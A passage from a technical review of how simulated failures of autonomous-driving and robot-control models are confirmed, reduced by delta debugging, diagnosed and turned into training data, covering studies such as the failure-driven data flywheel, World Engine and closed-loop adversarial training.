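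Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three simulators indicates a true defect in the driving system. That is reasonable for a lane-keeping test, but simulators that share the same simplifications can all produce the same false failure. A failure in only one simulator may still be real, for example when that simulator is the more realistic one. BeamNG models vehicles as deformable bodies, while Udacity and Donkey treat them as rigid, and Birchler and colleagues say that rigid-body simulation cannot accurately reproduce crashes. When simulators disagree, engineers need to find out how they differ before discarding the failure.

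A replay can sometimes reveal the cause of a failure without a second simulator. In the flakiest scenario of the 2025 CARLA study, Osikowicz and colleagues saw the car pass through a street barrier because of a software bug.

### Reducing the scenario to its essentials

Even after a failure is confirmed, the test that produced it may contain far more detail than an engineer can inspect. Delta debugging, which Zeller and Hildebrandt introduced for ordinary software, removes parts of the test as long as it still fails.

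Suppose a car crashes in a scenario with eight other vehicles, and the crash requires both vehicles 3 and 7. The program first tries vehicles 1 to 4 alone and then 5 to 8 alone, and the car passes both times. It then divides the vehicles into four pairs. No pair alone causes a crash, so the program tries leaving out one pair at a time. The car still crashes without vehicles 1 and 2, so the program removes them permanently, and later it does the same with 5 and 6. It then tries removing the remaining four one at a time until only 3 and 7 are left. Removing either of these prevents the crash, so the program stops. The result is 1-minimal, which means that removing any single element makes the failure disappear.

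The method relies on each trial giving a definite answer. If the car passes once by chance after the program has removed vehicles 1 and 2, the program will keep two vehicles that have nothing to do with the crash. If the car crashes for an unrelated reason, the program may remove a vehicle that contributed to the original crash.

In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) adapted the method to flaky scenarios. Their program runs the original scenario repeatedly, 30 times by default, and groups the failures, since the same scenario can fail in different ways. By default, it targets the largest group. It then cuts everything after the failure, drops the first half of what remains and runs the shortened scenario 30 times.

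The program accepts the shortened version if the target failure does not occur much less often than before and a statistical test finds no difference in the failure's measured details, such as where a robot left its track. Under the first condition, the odds of the failure in the original may be at most 1.68 times the odds in the shortened version. If the original failed in the target way in 15 of 30 runs, the shortened version must do so in at least 12. The second condition is weak when failures are rare, because the test has too little data to detect a difference. If the program accepts a version, it halves it again. Otherwise, it puts some of the removed part back.

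Running every candidate 30 times is slow, so a faster variant runs each candidate once and continues if it fails in the expected way. It makes all 30 runs only when a candidate seems to pass and at the end, and it returns to an earlier version if the failure has disappeared. This saved a statistically significant amount of time in two of six elevator scenarios, one of three rover circuits and three of five robot-arm tasks. A third variant also looks for natural starting points, such as moments when all the elevators are stationary. It helped in some cases, but in one elevator scenario it took about 43 minutes longer on average.

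Valle and colleagues tested the method on three systems that are flaky for different reasons:

- An industrial program that assigns elevators to passengers. The simulator is deterministic, but the program uses a randomised search. Each test covers a full day with 3,105 to 6,558 passengers.
- A small rover that follows a track using a camera and a neural network. Its randomness comes from the simulated physics and from varying delays in image processing and communication.
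- Robot arms controlled by GR00T N1.7, an Nvidia model that turns images and written instructions into movements. The model uses random noise to generate its actions.

The averages below are for the third variant with 30 runs per full check:

| System | Reduction in time up to the failure | Runs of the reduced scenario that reproduce the failure | Time to reduce one scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators, six scenarios | 83–96% | 95–100% | 1.7–3.6 hours |
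| Rover, three circuits | 60–84% | 93–100% | 3.3–6.8 hours |
| Robot arm, three long tasks | 93% | 75–99% | 5–10 minutes |

The robot-arm runs all reached the shortest length the procedure allowed, so the failures might need even fewer actions. The number of reruns mattered most for the rover. For one circuit, the reduced scenario reproduced the failure 56% of the time with ten runs per check and 100% of the time with 30. Using 40 runs took longer in every case and didn't consistently improve the results.

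Reduced scenarios also reproduced the failure more often than the originals. Valle and colleagues suggest that long runs accumulate random variation unrelated to the failure, and that shortening them removes much of it. This makes a reduced scenario more useful for debugging, but its failure rate is not that of the original. For example, a rover that starts just before a bend, pointing the wrong way, will leave the track almost every time, even if in the original scenario it rarely reaches the bend in that position.

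Reducing a failing run can also remove the cause of the failure. In the rover example that Valle and colleagues use to explain the method, the original run has 20 waypoints, and the reduced one starts at the fourteenth, three waypoints before the rover leaves the track. If the mistake was a bad turn at the tenth waypoint, the reduced run would show only its consequences, and an engineer might blame the bend. The researchers acknowledge that some failures depend on earlier events, such as congestion that builds up around the elevators. Engineers should therefore check how the original run reached the reduced scenario's starting point before settling on an explanation.

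A team can still retrain without reducing the failing scenario to the conditions that caused the failure, but it has less basis for choosing what to put in the new data. For example, a simulated crash may include eight vehicles, rain and a low sun when only two of the vehicles were needed to produce it.

### Grouping failures and testing the cause

A search may return hundreds of failures with the same cause. Sorokin and colleagues sorted roads into a map of cells by their sharpest curvature and number of turns, then reran three failures from each cell that contained any. In one example, the map held 412 tests and 13 cells with failures, so at most 39 failures needed reruns. In preliminary experiments, taking five failures per cell did not significantly change the results.

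Such a map groups similar-looking roads, but Valle and colleagues group runs by how they end, and found that the grouping method has to suit the data. For the elevators they used K-means, which assigns each failure to the nearest of several centres. On the rover data, K-means split failures into three groups although their spread was only about 5 centimetres, a negligible amount for this system. A Gaussian mixture model, which allows for overlapping, bell-shaped groups, correctly put them in one group.

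Neither approach identifies causes directly. A rover may leave the track at the same place twice for different reasons, such as a late camera image and a poor steering decision. If engineers treat the two as one problem, a repair for the first will seem to work only some of the time. If they split one cause into several groups, they will repeat the investigation and may add too many copies of the same case to the training data. The groups are most useful for choosing which failures to examine first.

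To test a suspected cause, engineers change only that factor and rerun the scenario, as Fremont and colleagues did when they switched off the shadows. If the scenario is flaky, they need many runs with and without the change. Suppose a car crashes in 6 of 10 runs with rain and 3 of 10 without it. Even if rain made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance more than a third of the time. With 30 crashes in 50 runs and 15 in 50, chance would be an unlikely explanation. A reduced scenario helps because it is shorter, so the team can run it more times, and because it usually fails more consistently, so the team needs fewer runs.

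The test can show that a condition contributes to the failure, but not that it is the only cause. If the car crashes only when it is both dark and raining, removing either condition prevents the crash. Engineers can learn more by adding the suspected cause to a scenario that the car passes. If adding rain to a daytime scenario never makes the car fail, rain alone doesn't explain the crash, and training on rainy daytime scenes probably wouldn't fix the problem.

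Researchers have begun to automate diagnosis and repair. *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) cites ROCAS, which searches for the root cause of a driving accident by altering both the software and the physical scene. It also cites FixDrive, which repairs driving behaviour automatically at a stated cost of $0.08 per violation. A team could afford to run FixDrive on every failure at that price, but the repair may still address the wrong cause. The 83% accuracy that Jodat and colleagues measured is for predicting which tests fail, so it does not show whether a diagnosis is correct. The team therefore needs to check an automatic diagnosis the same way as a human one, by changing only the suspected cause and comparing enough runs.

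### Choosing the remedy

Only some causes require retraining. Missing data and wrong labels both make a model's estimates inaccurate, but they need different repairs. If annotators have consistently measured the distance to the far side of an obstacle instead of the near side, more images labelled the same way will reinforce the error. A failure can also have several causes, such as a poor estimate and a controller that reacts too strongly to it. The team can then repair whichever is safer to change, or both.

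| Cause | Evidence | Remedy | Retrain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | The failure disappears when the system gets true values, and the training set has few similar cases | Add suitable data, or redesign the system to tolerate the error | Yes, if the team adds data |
| Wrong labels | The training set has similar cases, but their labels are incorrect | Correct the labels and check others made in the same way | Yes |
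| Faulty controller code | The failure remains when the system gets true values, but another controller passes | Fix the code | No |
| Wrong requirement | Experts consider the behaviour acceptable, or no controller could meet the requirement | Rewrite the requirement and re-evaluate earlier runs | No, unless the model was trained on the same requirement |
| Simulator defect | The replay shows something impossible, or engineers trace a disagreement between simulators to a bug | Fix the simulator and rerun the affected scenarios | No, unless the defect also affected the training data |
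| Condition outside the intended use | The scenario breaks a documented limit or assumption | Exclude it from the search for model faults, and add a safeguard if it could occur in practice | No, unless the team decides to extend the intended use |

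## Turning failures into training data

If missing data caused the failure, the team has to decide what data to add, where the correct answers will come from and how much of the old training data to keep. These choices mattered for TaxiNet, where extra images of the runway intersection helped in one training recipe and hurt in another.

### Counterexample-guided augmentation

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, added failures to the training set of a neural network that draws boxes around cars. Their image generator pasted one to three cars onto a picture of a road, using 14 settings, including the background, the cars' positions and the brightness. An image counted as a counterexample if fewer than 75% of the network's boxes were correct or if the network found fewer than 75% of the cars. The generator had placed the cars, so it could label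 each counterexample automatically.

The network was trained on 1,500 generated images. On ordinary test images, its precision (the share of its boxes that were correct) and recall (the share of cars it found) were above 98%. On counterexamples found by random sampling, they were 62% and 74%. Adding 750 other random counterexamples to the training set raised them to 76% and 87%. Standard augmentation, which crops, flips and blurs existing images, raised them to 69% and 81%.

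The experiment had no control that added 750 ordinary new images from the same generator. In the TaxiNet study, ordinary images helped more than images of failures, so some of the gain here may have come from new images of any kind.

Dreossi and colleagues also recorded each counterexample in an error table, with columns for features such as car model, background and brightness. For numerical features, they calculated the direction in which the failures varied most. For the others, they found the most common combinations. Of 500 counterexamples, 13 showed a forest road with one white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera. The researchers concluded that the network does not detect white cars driving away on forest roads. This is weak evidence, because the table lists only failures and does not show how often the network handled the same combination correctly.

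The table was more useful for guiding the search. Sampling from the backgrounds and cars it highlighted produced 329 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for uniform random sampling. Training on 250 of these images worked about as well as training on 750 unguided ones.

Counterexamples became harder to find as the researchers repeated the process. The first round took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50. They treat the growing difficulty as an informal sign that the network deserves more trust. But the generator had only 35 backgrounds and 36 car models, so the search could stop finding counterexamples while the network still failed on cars absent from its training data.

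### Failures, variants or a new mixture

Humeniuk, Ben Braiek and colleagues also trained on the failures themselves, but found them in closed-loop simulation (*In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators*, 2024). Their framework, MARTENS, tests robot arms that move boxes from a conveyor belt to a pallet, using a neural network to locate the boxes. An evolutionary search varied the lighting and the boxes' positions and angles. The researchers then post-trained the network on images from failed tests and from near-failures, in which the arm succeeded although the network was off by more than 1 cm or 5 degrees.

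The retrained networks passed more than 99% of the tests when the researchers reran them. However, the training images came from the same scenes, so this result is weak evidence of how the networks perform on new ones. Tests on real photographs, about 100 for each of two arms, give better evidence. On a standard detection score from 0 to 1, one network improved from 0.911 to 0.915 and the other from 0.723 to 0.822. Better vision could not fix the few remaining failures, in which the arm shook before placing a box or the gripper did not fit between two boxes.

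Zhu, Tran and colleagues, in *A Scenario-Based Functional Testing Approach to Improving DNN Performance*, argue that failing inputs are too rare to improve a model by themselves. They studied a racing car's cone detector and saw from its errors that it often missed orange cones. Only 65 of the 4,738 cones in the training images were orange. They wrote a program to recolour blue cones orange and trained the detector on the altered images, which raised its score on orange cones from 50% to 66%. This worked better than training on 145 new photographs of real orange cones.

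Robots can learn from variants of a failure too. In *F4R*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuild a real robot's failure in simulation, but warn that training on a single reconstructed scene may cause overfitting. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, analyzes the video and identifies the conditions behind the failure. The program then varies those conditions around their original values and keeps everything else fixed. The retrained robots succeeded in 90% of trials under unfamiliar conditions, 18.75 percentage points more than robots trained on new human demonstrations with the same budget. The method also includes reinforcement learning, so the variants alone may not explain the gain. It depends heavily on the diagnosis, because if the vision-language model identifies the wrong condition, the real cause stays the same in every variant.

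*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) creates entirely new driving scenarios based on a diagnosis of the driving model's weaknesses. The program looks for moments when the driving model relies on irrelevant parts of the image, gives inconsistent answers to repeated queries, or changes its steering or pedals abruptly. A vision-language model describes what went wrong in the worst stretches, and a language model plans scenarios that target the weakness. In one case, a vehicle approached on the wrong side of the road, and the driving model kept accelerating, steered almost straight and braked only at the last moment. The new scenarios therefore kept the same intersection but required early braking.

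Each new scenario has to pass four checks:

- The simulator can run it from start to finish.
- Every vehicle's motion is physically possible.
- The other traffic follows the rules of the road.
- The scenario still provokes the diagnosed failure.

The program repairs or rejects a scenario that fails any of the first three checks, and rejects one that fails the last. The traffic-rule check is meant to remove crashes that no driver could avoid. Do and colleagues give the example of a vehicle forced to drive the wrong way into traffic. But wrong-way drivers are one of their five test categories, and the retrained models handled 81% to 93% of those tests. Some crashes caused by rule-breakers are evidently avoidable, so running a reference driver through each scenario would be a better check.

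Retraining with SPHINX raised the average success rates of four driving models from between 22% and 37% to between 86% and 93%. Two earlier methods that do not diagnose the model's weaknesses reached 42% to 54% and 58% to 70%. These figures need caution because the test set pooled scenarios from all three methods, so the models retrained with SPHINX faced some scenarios of the kind they had trained on. The ranking may depend on how many scenarios came from each method.

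A team can also adjust the whole training mixture instead of responding to individual failures. In *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep all their real driving data and add a fixed number of synthetic scenes from a large pool. They group similar scenes, measure the model's performance on each group after every round, and estimate how much more data from each group would help. The next round favours the groups with the largest expected gains, so a group with many failures may receive little new data if extra examples have not helped before. They also report that adding all the available synthetic data is inefficient and often makes the model worse.

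### Where the correct answers come from

A failure is useful for training only if the team knows what the model should have done. For a network that detects objects, the simulator usually supplies the answer, because it stores the position of every object. But some of those objects may not be visible in the camera image. When Zhu and colleagues added artificial fog to their test photographs, some cones disappeared completely, and a person had to remove their labels. If such labels stayed in a training set, the network would learn to report cones that are not visible.

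A model that steers or brakes needs training data that gives the right action as well as the right positions. The right action often comes from a rule-based expert, a program that chooses what to do using the simulator's exact information. *SAFER* (2026) describes how to collect these actions for mistakes. The researchers add noise to the driving commands or script events in which the car waits when it should go, or goes when it should brake. The expert then labels every situation the car reaches with the right action. The resulting data shows how to recover from errors, which recordings of good driving rarely do. The researchers suggest that the same method could work on a proving ground with a safety driver.

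Yu and colleagues' program adapts movements from the robot's earlier successes to the new scenes, tries them in simulation, and keeps those that work. It does this without a rule-based expert.

### How much old data to keep

Training only on failures can make a model forget what it already knew. Humeniuk and colleagues reduced this risk by training for fewer epochs, without replaying any old data. Zhu and colleagues replayed a random 10% of the original images. They also varied the number of recoloured images, and performance peaked when that number was 30% of the size of the original training set.

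Other studies found different best proportions. In *Learning What to Fail On* (2026), which selects adversarial examples by their meaning and wording, the strongest method worked best with about one such example for every four original ones. Dreossi and colleagues got the best results when counterexamples made up 17% of the training set in the first round and 50% in the second. No ratio appears to suit every model, so a team has to test several and measure performance on the old task each time.

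### The failure-driven data flywheel

Luo, Sheng and colleagues combined these choices in a repeated cycle and measured what several of its parts contribute in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). They post-trained two vision-language-action models, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, which turn camera images and navigation commands into a planned path. They also tested LAW, a different kind of planner.

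In the main task, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. The researchers' driving logs contained no such events, so they rebuilt 140 recorded street scenes in 3D and inserted the parked vehicle and the pedestrian. They used 100 scenes for training, 20 for development and 20 for a sealed test set.

The difficulty of a scenario depends on the time to collision when the pedestrian comes into view. The researchers assume that the car is travelling at 4 m/s, takes half a second to react and must stop 1 metre short. If the time to collision is d seconds, the car is 4d metres away. It covers 2 metres before it reacts, which leaves 4d − 3 metres for braking, so the required deceleration is:

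a = 4² / (2(4d − 3)) = 8 / (4d − 3)

This gives 1.6 m/s² for a 2-second warning and 5.7 m/s² for a 1.1-second warning. The researchers discard scenarios in which their rule-based expert would have to brake harder than 8 m/s², so the model does not train on collisions the expert could not avoid.

#### The failure map and the quotas

The researchers divide the time to collision, which ranges from 1.1 to 2 seconds, into four bins with boundaries at 1.15, 1.35 and 1.6 seconds. The first round uses 500 new scenarios, split evenly across the bins. After each round, the researchers test the model on 200 fixed development scenarios, 50 per bin. A scenario counts as a failure if the model's planned path hits the pedestrian at any of several moments around when the pedestrian appears. The failure rates of the four bins make up the failure map.

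Each later round adds 400 new scenarios. If m(b) is the failure rate in bin b, that bin's share of them is:

q(b) = max(m(b), ε) / Σ max(m(b′), ε)

The sum runs over all the bins. The constant ε, which Luo and colleagues set to 0.05, ensures every bin gets some scenarios. Suppose the failure rates are 60%, 25%, 10% and 2%. The formula raises the last to 5%, so the four values total 100% and the bins get 240, 100, 40 and 20 scenarios. If the first bin's rate then falls to 30% and the others stay the same, the next round's quotas are about 171, 143, 57 and 29.

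The quotas depend only on how often the model fails, not on how common a situation is in traffic or whether more data has helped before. A bin where training makes no difference would keep receiving the most scenarios.

#### Paired controls and old data

A model can avoid pedestrians by braking for every parked vehicle. To discourage this, the researchers pair each scenario with a control that has the same street and parked vehicle but no pedestrian. The expert slows down in both versions, then brakes for the pedestrian in one and drives on in the other. The two versions look identical until the pedestrian appears, so the model has to learn to respond to the pedestrian.

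Paired controls make up about 30% of the generated data. The rest comes mainly from the scenarios with pedestrians, with smaller amounts from unaltered street scenes and earlier rounds. The researchers then mix in original driving data so that it makes up 80% of the training examples.

#### Choosing which version to keep

Training saves a version of the model, called a checkpoint, after every epoch. The researchers choose the checkpoint with the best collision-free rate on the development scenarios, provided it meets three main conditions:

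- It brakes unnecessarily in no more than 10% of checks on the paired controls.
- It stays stopped in at least 70% of the checks where it should wait.
- Its error on the original driving data is no more than 10% above the base model's.

The new checkpoint replaces the previous round's model if that model broke one of the conditions. Otherwise, the new checkpoint replaces it only if the new one has a higher collision-free rate. The researchers use the sealed test set only to report results.

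#### What the cycle achieved

Over five rounds, the collision-free rate on the sealed test set rose from 0.390 to 0.765 for ReCogDrive and from 0.261 to 0.579 for AutoVLA. This rate is the share of checked plans that avoid the pedestrian. Each scenario includes several checks, so the rate is not the share of scenarios the car completes safely. ReCogDrive made most of its gain in the first round, reaching 0.667 before the failure map influenced any quotas.

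Luo and colleagues tested how much the map helped by training several versions of ReCogDrive for the same number of steps. Uniform quotas and random sampling both scored about 0.69, a map frozen after the first round scored 0.723, and an updated map scored 0.751. The evidence for updating the map is weaker than the evidence for using one, because the frozen and updated maps scored the same after 80% of the training and the study gives only one result for each. The 95% interval around 0.751 runs from 0.715 to 0.787, which includes the frozen map's score, and it counts only the uncertainty from the choice of test scenes.

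Both vision-language-action models mainly learned the expert's habit of slowing down before a parked vehicle. ReCogDrive did so in 63% of the relevant checks, up from 30%. But when the pedestrian appeared, its plan was more than a metre shorter than in the paired control in only 18.5% of cases, up from 4.5%. Slowing down early helps with pedestrians behind parked vehicles but might do little for one who steps out from somewhere else.

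The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. These ReCogDrive runs were shorter than the main experiment, so the full method scores 0.751 here instead of 0.765. Control progress is the distance the model plans to drive when there is no pedestrian, as a fraction of the expert's.

| Version | Collision-free rate | Control progress | Plans that shorten for the pedestrian | Change in error on original data |
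|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.390 | 0.884 | 4.5% | – |
| Full method | 0.751 | 0.669 | 16.5% | +5.4% |
| No paired controls | 0.944 | 0.224 | 3.5% | +3.6% |
| No checks on the rendered images | 0.804 | 0.615 | 9.5% | +4.3% |
| No original data | 0.796 | 0.670 | 13.0% | +41.3% |
| Every round's candidate accepted | 0.701 | 0.750 | 16.5% | +4.3% |

Three of the four changes raised the collision-free rate while making the model worse in other ways. Without paired controls, the rate rose to 0.944 because the car braked indiscriminately. A merge gate might not have caught this, because the model braked unnecessarily in 5% of checks, within the researchers' 10% limit, and their conditions for this test set no minimum for control progress.

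The image checks remove scenarios in which the pedestrian appears at the wrong time, looks too small or cannot be recognised by a standard detector. Without these checks, the model again relied more on early slowing and less on responding to the pedestrian. Leaving out the original data caused severe forgetting. Replaying 50% original data gave a collision-free rate of 0.767 and raised the error by only 4.3%, so the chosen 80% was not clearly the best.

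LAW's results show how misleading the collision-free rate can be. The model started with a rate of 0.967 because it barely moved, as its control progress of 0.113 shows. After five rounds, its collision-free rate had fallen to 0.791, but its control progress had risen to 0.872, making it a much more useful driving model.

Luo and colleagues then trained the two vision-language-action models to stop at stop signs. After four rounds, AutoVLA stopped correctly in 90% of cases when training started from its base version, but in only 60% when it started from the version already trained on pedestrians. Its collision-free rate on the pedestrian task stayed almost the same, at 0.569 compared with 0.579. ReCogDrive also learned the second task more slowly after the first, reaching 36% instead of 67%. Repairing one failure after another may therefore make each new repair harder.

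### When the model does the driving

The collision-free rates come from open-loop tests on images from the expert's route. The researchers ran 163 of the test scenarios in closed-loop simulation and measured how often the model passed the pedestrian safely. After open-loop post-training, AutoVLA's open-loop score more than doubled, but in closed-loop simulation its safe-passage rate fell from 0.595 to 0.227 and its rate of collisions with pedestrians rose from 0.356 to 0.749.

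One likely reason is that the training images came from the expert's route. When the model drives, small errors can take it into situations the expert never reached. The researchers therefore added two rounds of closed-loop post-training, in which the model drove in the simulator and the expert supplied the correct plan from wherever the model ended up. This training was still supervised, with no reward. AutoVLA's safe passages rose to 0.785.

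The researchers also tested ReCogDrive on a full-size van in an empty car park, where they used a rope to pull a child-sized dummy out from behind a parked vehicle. The model controlled the van's speed. A trial counted as a safe passage if the safety driver did not have to brake to prevent a collision.

| Version | AutoVLA in simulation | ReCogDrive in simulation | ReCogDrive on the van |
|---|---|---|---|
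| Base model | 0.595 | 0.153 | 1 of 5 |
| After open-loop post-training | 0.227 | 0.429 | 4 of 5 |
| After closed-loop post-training | 0.785 | 0.859 | 2 of 5 |

The version that did best in simulation passed only two of its five trials on the van. Luo and colleagues suggest that closed-loop post-training improved the wrong part of the plan. The simulator carries out only the first half-second of each plan before the model replaces it with a new one, so the later parts matter less during training. On the van, ReCogDrive took about 0.8 seconds to produce a plan, by which time the first half-second may have been out of date.

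Five trials are too few to show which version is better. A success rate of 4 out of 5 is compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 99% at the 95% confidence level. If the base and open-loop versions were equally good, a difference as large as 1 pass against 4 would still occur about one time in five. A difference at least as large as the one between the two post-trained versions, which passed 4 and 2 trials, would occur by chance more than half the time.

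The van's speed also gives some support for the open-loop version. With that version, the van was typically travelling at 2.87 m/s when the dummy appeared, compared with 3.98 m/s for the base model and 4.36 m/s for the closed-loop version. It was driving more cautiously near the parked vehicle, as it had learned to do in simulation. But none of the three versions brought the van to a complete stop.

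## Retraining by reinforcement learning inside the simulator

Luo and colleagues still needed a rule-based expert in their closed-loop rounds to supply the correct plan for each situation the model reached. Reinforcement learning does not need these plans. The model tries different manoeuvres in the failure scenario, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring manoeuvres more likely.

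### Why practise instead of copying

Recordings of human driving often don't include the actions a model needs to correct its own mistakes. If the model has drifted two metres from the path the human took, the human's next move may no longer be possible. An expert program can plan from any position, but a model trained to copy it also learns its tendencies, such as slowing down for parked vehicles.

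Practice takes many attempts because a reward carries much less information than a correct answer. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, contrasts a teacher's dense guidance with the single number that a reward provides. An expert's plan gives the right position at every moment, while a score of zero after a crash doesn't show whether braking or steering would have prevented it, so the model has to find out by trying.

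*World Engine* (2026), by Li, Chen and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, Huawei and other institutions, describes a system that retrains driving models by reinforcement learning inside a simulator. The team released the system in June 2026. It has the three things such retraining needs: a reward, traffic that reacts to the car, and a penalty if the retrained model drifts too far from the old one.

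#### The reward

World Engine computes the reward at each step as:

r = r_collision × r_road × (5·r_progress + 5·r_margin + 2·r_comfort) / 12

Either of the first two factors can reduce the whole score to 0. The collision factor is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits one stationary object and 0 if it hits anything that moves. The road factor drops from 1 to 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area. Progress is the distance covered as a fraction of the distance a planning program estimates the car could safely cover. The margin term is 1 if the car is more than a second away from any collision at current speeds, and the comfort term is 1 if acceleration and steering stay within human limits.

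A car that stops and waits safely scores 7/12, or 0.58, because it loses only the progress term. A car that makes full progress but comes within a second of a collision also scores 0.58. One that makes 60% of the possible progress with a safe margin scores 0.83. Li and colleagues found that giving progress and margin equal weights helped to prevent both stopping indefinitely and speeding through near misses.

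#### The traffic

Cars that only replay their recorded paths don't react to the model. If the model brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind will hit it, and no other car will yield to it. World Engine can replay recorded traffic, use a simple rule-based driver that keeps its distance from the car ahead, or generate traffic with a learned model. It can mix all three in one scenario.

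#### The penalty for drifting

To limit forgetting, World Engine subtracts a penalty from the reward and trains the model to maximise the difference:

max over φ of E[ R(τ) − λ Σₜ KL(π_φ(·|oₜ) ‖ π_ref(·|oₜ)) ]

Here τ is one drive and R(τ) is its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. When the model sees the camera images oₜ, π_φ gives the probability it assigns to each possible manoeuvre, and π_ref gives the probabilities of the old model. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones:

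KL(π_φ ‖ π_ref) = Σₐ π_φ(a|o) · ln[π_φ(a|o) / π_ref(a|o)]

Suppose the old model brakes 10% of the time in some situation and drives on otherwise. If the new model brakes half the time, the divergence is 0.51, and if it brakes 90% of the time, the divergence is 1.76. With λ = 0.1, the penalty for the second change is 0.18, so the change is worthwhile only if it raises the expected reward by more than that. If the old model had braked only 0.1% of the time, moving to 90% would produce a divergence of 5.9. The penalty therefore discourages learning a manoeuvre that the old model almost never used, even when the old model was wrong.

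The penalty also applies only to situations in the training data, so Li and colleagues mix ordinary recorded driving with the simulated drives, as Luo and colleagues did for supervised training.

### How World Engine turns failures into practice

The researchers first trained a base model of 58.3 million parameters to imitate human driving from eight cameras. They used about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, a public collection of driving logs.

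The researchers then looked for scenes in which the base model failed. For each recorded scene, they checked the model's planned path in a lightweight simulator, with the other vehicles on their recorded paths. They flagged the 5,340 scenes, about one in ten, in which the model hit something or left the road. Like any search of driving logs, this one misses dangers that nobody has recorded.

Next, the researchers rebuilt the flagged scenes in 3D with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs. The reconstruction keeps moving objects separate from the background, so they can move a car or give it a new path. The simulator can also draw the view from places the original camera never visited, though the images get worse as the simulated car moves away from the recorded route.

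A diffusion model of traffic then varied each scene by gradually turning random noise into paths for all the vehicles at once. The researchers steered the model in two ways. In one, they moved the end point of each nearby vehicle's path by up to a metre to get a slightly different version of the same danger. In the other, they gave one of the nearest vehicles a destination within a metre or two of the car's own, so that it was likely to cut in. The program discarded scenes in which a vehicle left the road or a collision was unavoidable from the start.

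Finally, the researchers ran the model in these scenes, kept the most informative moments, such as failures and near-failures, and post-trained the model on the resulting 31,508 frames. This took 11 hours, compared with 179 hours for the original training.

### What the practice achieved

Li and colleagues tested the models on 288 rare, failure-prone scenes from nuPlan's test data. A run succeeded if the car went four seconds without colliding or leaving the road. The overall score also accounts for progress, safety margin and comfort.

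| Post-training | Success on rare cases | Progress on rare cases | Overall score on rare cases | Open-loop score on common cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 73.66% | 46.71 | 60.98 | 85.64 |
| Copying human driving in rare logs | 74.51% | 47.59 | 61.87 | 87.50 |
| Reward, common logs | 69.63% | 51.02 | 60.21 | 87.69 |
| Reward, rare logs | 73.35% | 51.86 | 62.78 | 88.51 |
| Reward, rare scenes with replayed traffic | 87.20% | 32.49 | 63.22 | 82.61 |
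| Reward, rare scenes with reactive traffic | 77.96% | 56.74 | 67.33 | 88.53 |
| Reward, full World Engine | 88.89% | 47.66 | 70.12 | 88.95 |

On the recorded rare scenes, training with a reward led to no higher closed-loop success than copying the human driver. The large gains came only when the model trained on simulated versions of the scenes. The study did not include training that copied an expert's answers in the same simulated scenes, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reward rather than the scenes. Luo and colleagues' closed-loop rounds produced large gains without a reward.

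Post-training on logs of ordinary driving lowered the success rate by four percentage points, or about 12 of the 288 scenes. The drop may be due to chance, but training on these logs didn't fix the rare failures.

The model trained with replayed traffic came within two percentage points of the full system's success rate, but it got worse on common cases and made the least progress of any model, 30% less than the base model. Slow driving makes a four-second test easier to pass, but the full system made about as much progress as the base model, so slower driving doesn't explain its extra successes.

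Post-training also improved performance on rare cases more than doubling the original training data did. Li and colleagues estimate that it improved closed-loop performance as much as using about 14 times as much data would. They extrapolated this figure, since their largest training set was only about twice the size of the original.

### The production test at Huawei

The researchers then applied the method to Huawei's driving system, which runs on more than a million vehicles. They trained the base model on about 80,000 hours of driving and post-trained it on one million generated clips mixed with five million ordinary ones. A smaller share of scenes caused failures than in the nuPlan experiment, as expected from a stronger model.

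The researchers tested both versions in closed-loop simulation on the computer that the production cars use. In 643 rare scenarios where another car cuts in, collisions with that car fell by 45.5%. In 1,206 other rare scenarios, collisions at intersections fell by 24.1% and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists by 15.8%. The second gain may be smaller because the traffic model, as the researchers say, is less realistic for pedestrians and cyclists. In 10,986 common scenarios, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2% and with stationary ones by 20.0%, so there was no sign that retraining had made ordinary driving worse.

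These percentages don't show how many collisions there were. A fall from 11 to 6 and a fall from 110 to 60 are both 45.5% reductions, but the first could easily be due to chance.

The road test covered about 200 km in Shanghai, in two daytime runs and one at night. The base model needed one intervention, when it tried to accelerate as a neighbouring car began to merge and the other driver had to abandon the lane change. The post-trained model needed no interventions and later adjusted its speed smoothly in a similar situation.

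The test is so short that it gives almost no evidence about which model is safer. If both models were equally likely to need an intervention, a single intervention would still happen with the base model half the time. Zero interventions in 200 km is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of one every 67 km. To show that interventions are rarer than one per 1,000 km, the team would have to drive about 3,000 km without any. The test does show that a model post-trained on simulated images can drive a real car through a city, which a simulator can't establish.

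### Practising against an adversary

World Engine's generated cut-ins have a predecessor in Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, short for closed-loop adversarial training. There, the traffic changes throughout training to exploit the driving model's current weaknesses. The objective is:

max over π of min over f in F of J(π, f)

The driving model is π, the behaviour of the traffic is f, and J is the expected total reward, which rises with distance travelled towards the destination and falls with each collision. The model learns to maximise J against the traffic behaviour that minimises it. The set F restricts the traffic to realistic behaviour, since otherwise the other cars could ram the model's car.

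In each training episode, the program picks a recorded scene and one opponent vehicle. A motion predictor proposes 32 paths the opponent might take and estimates how likely each one is. The program compares these with the model's last five drives through the same scene and gives path i the score:

Pᵢ × Σⱼ Pⱼ · cᵢⱼ

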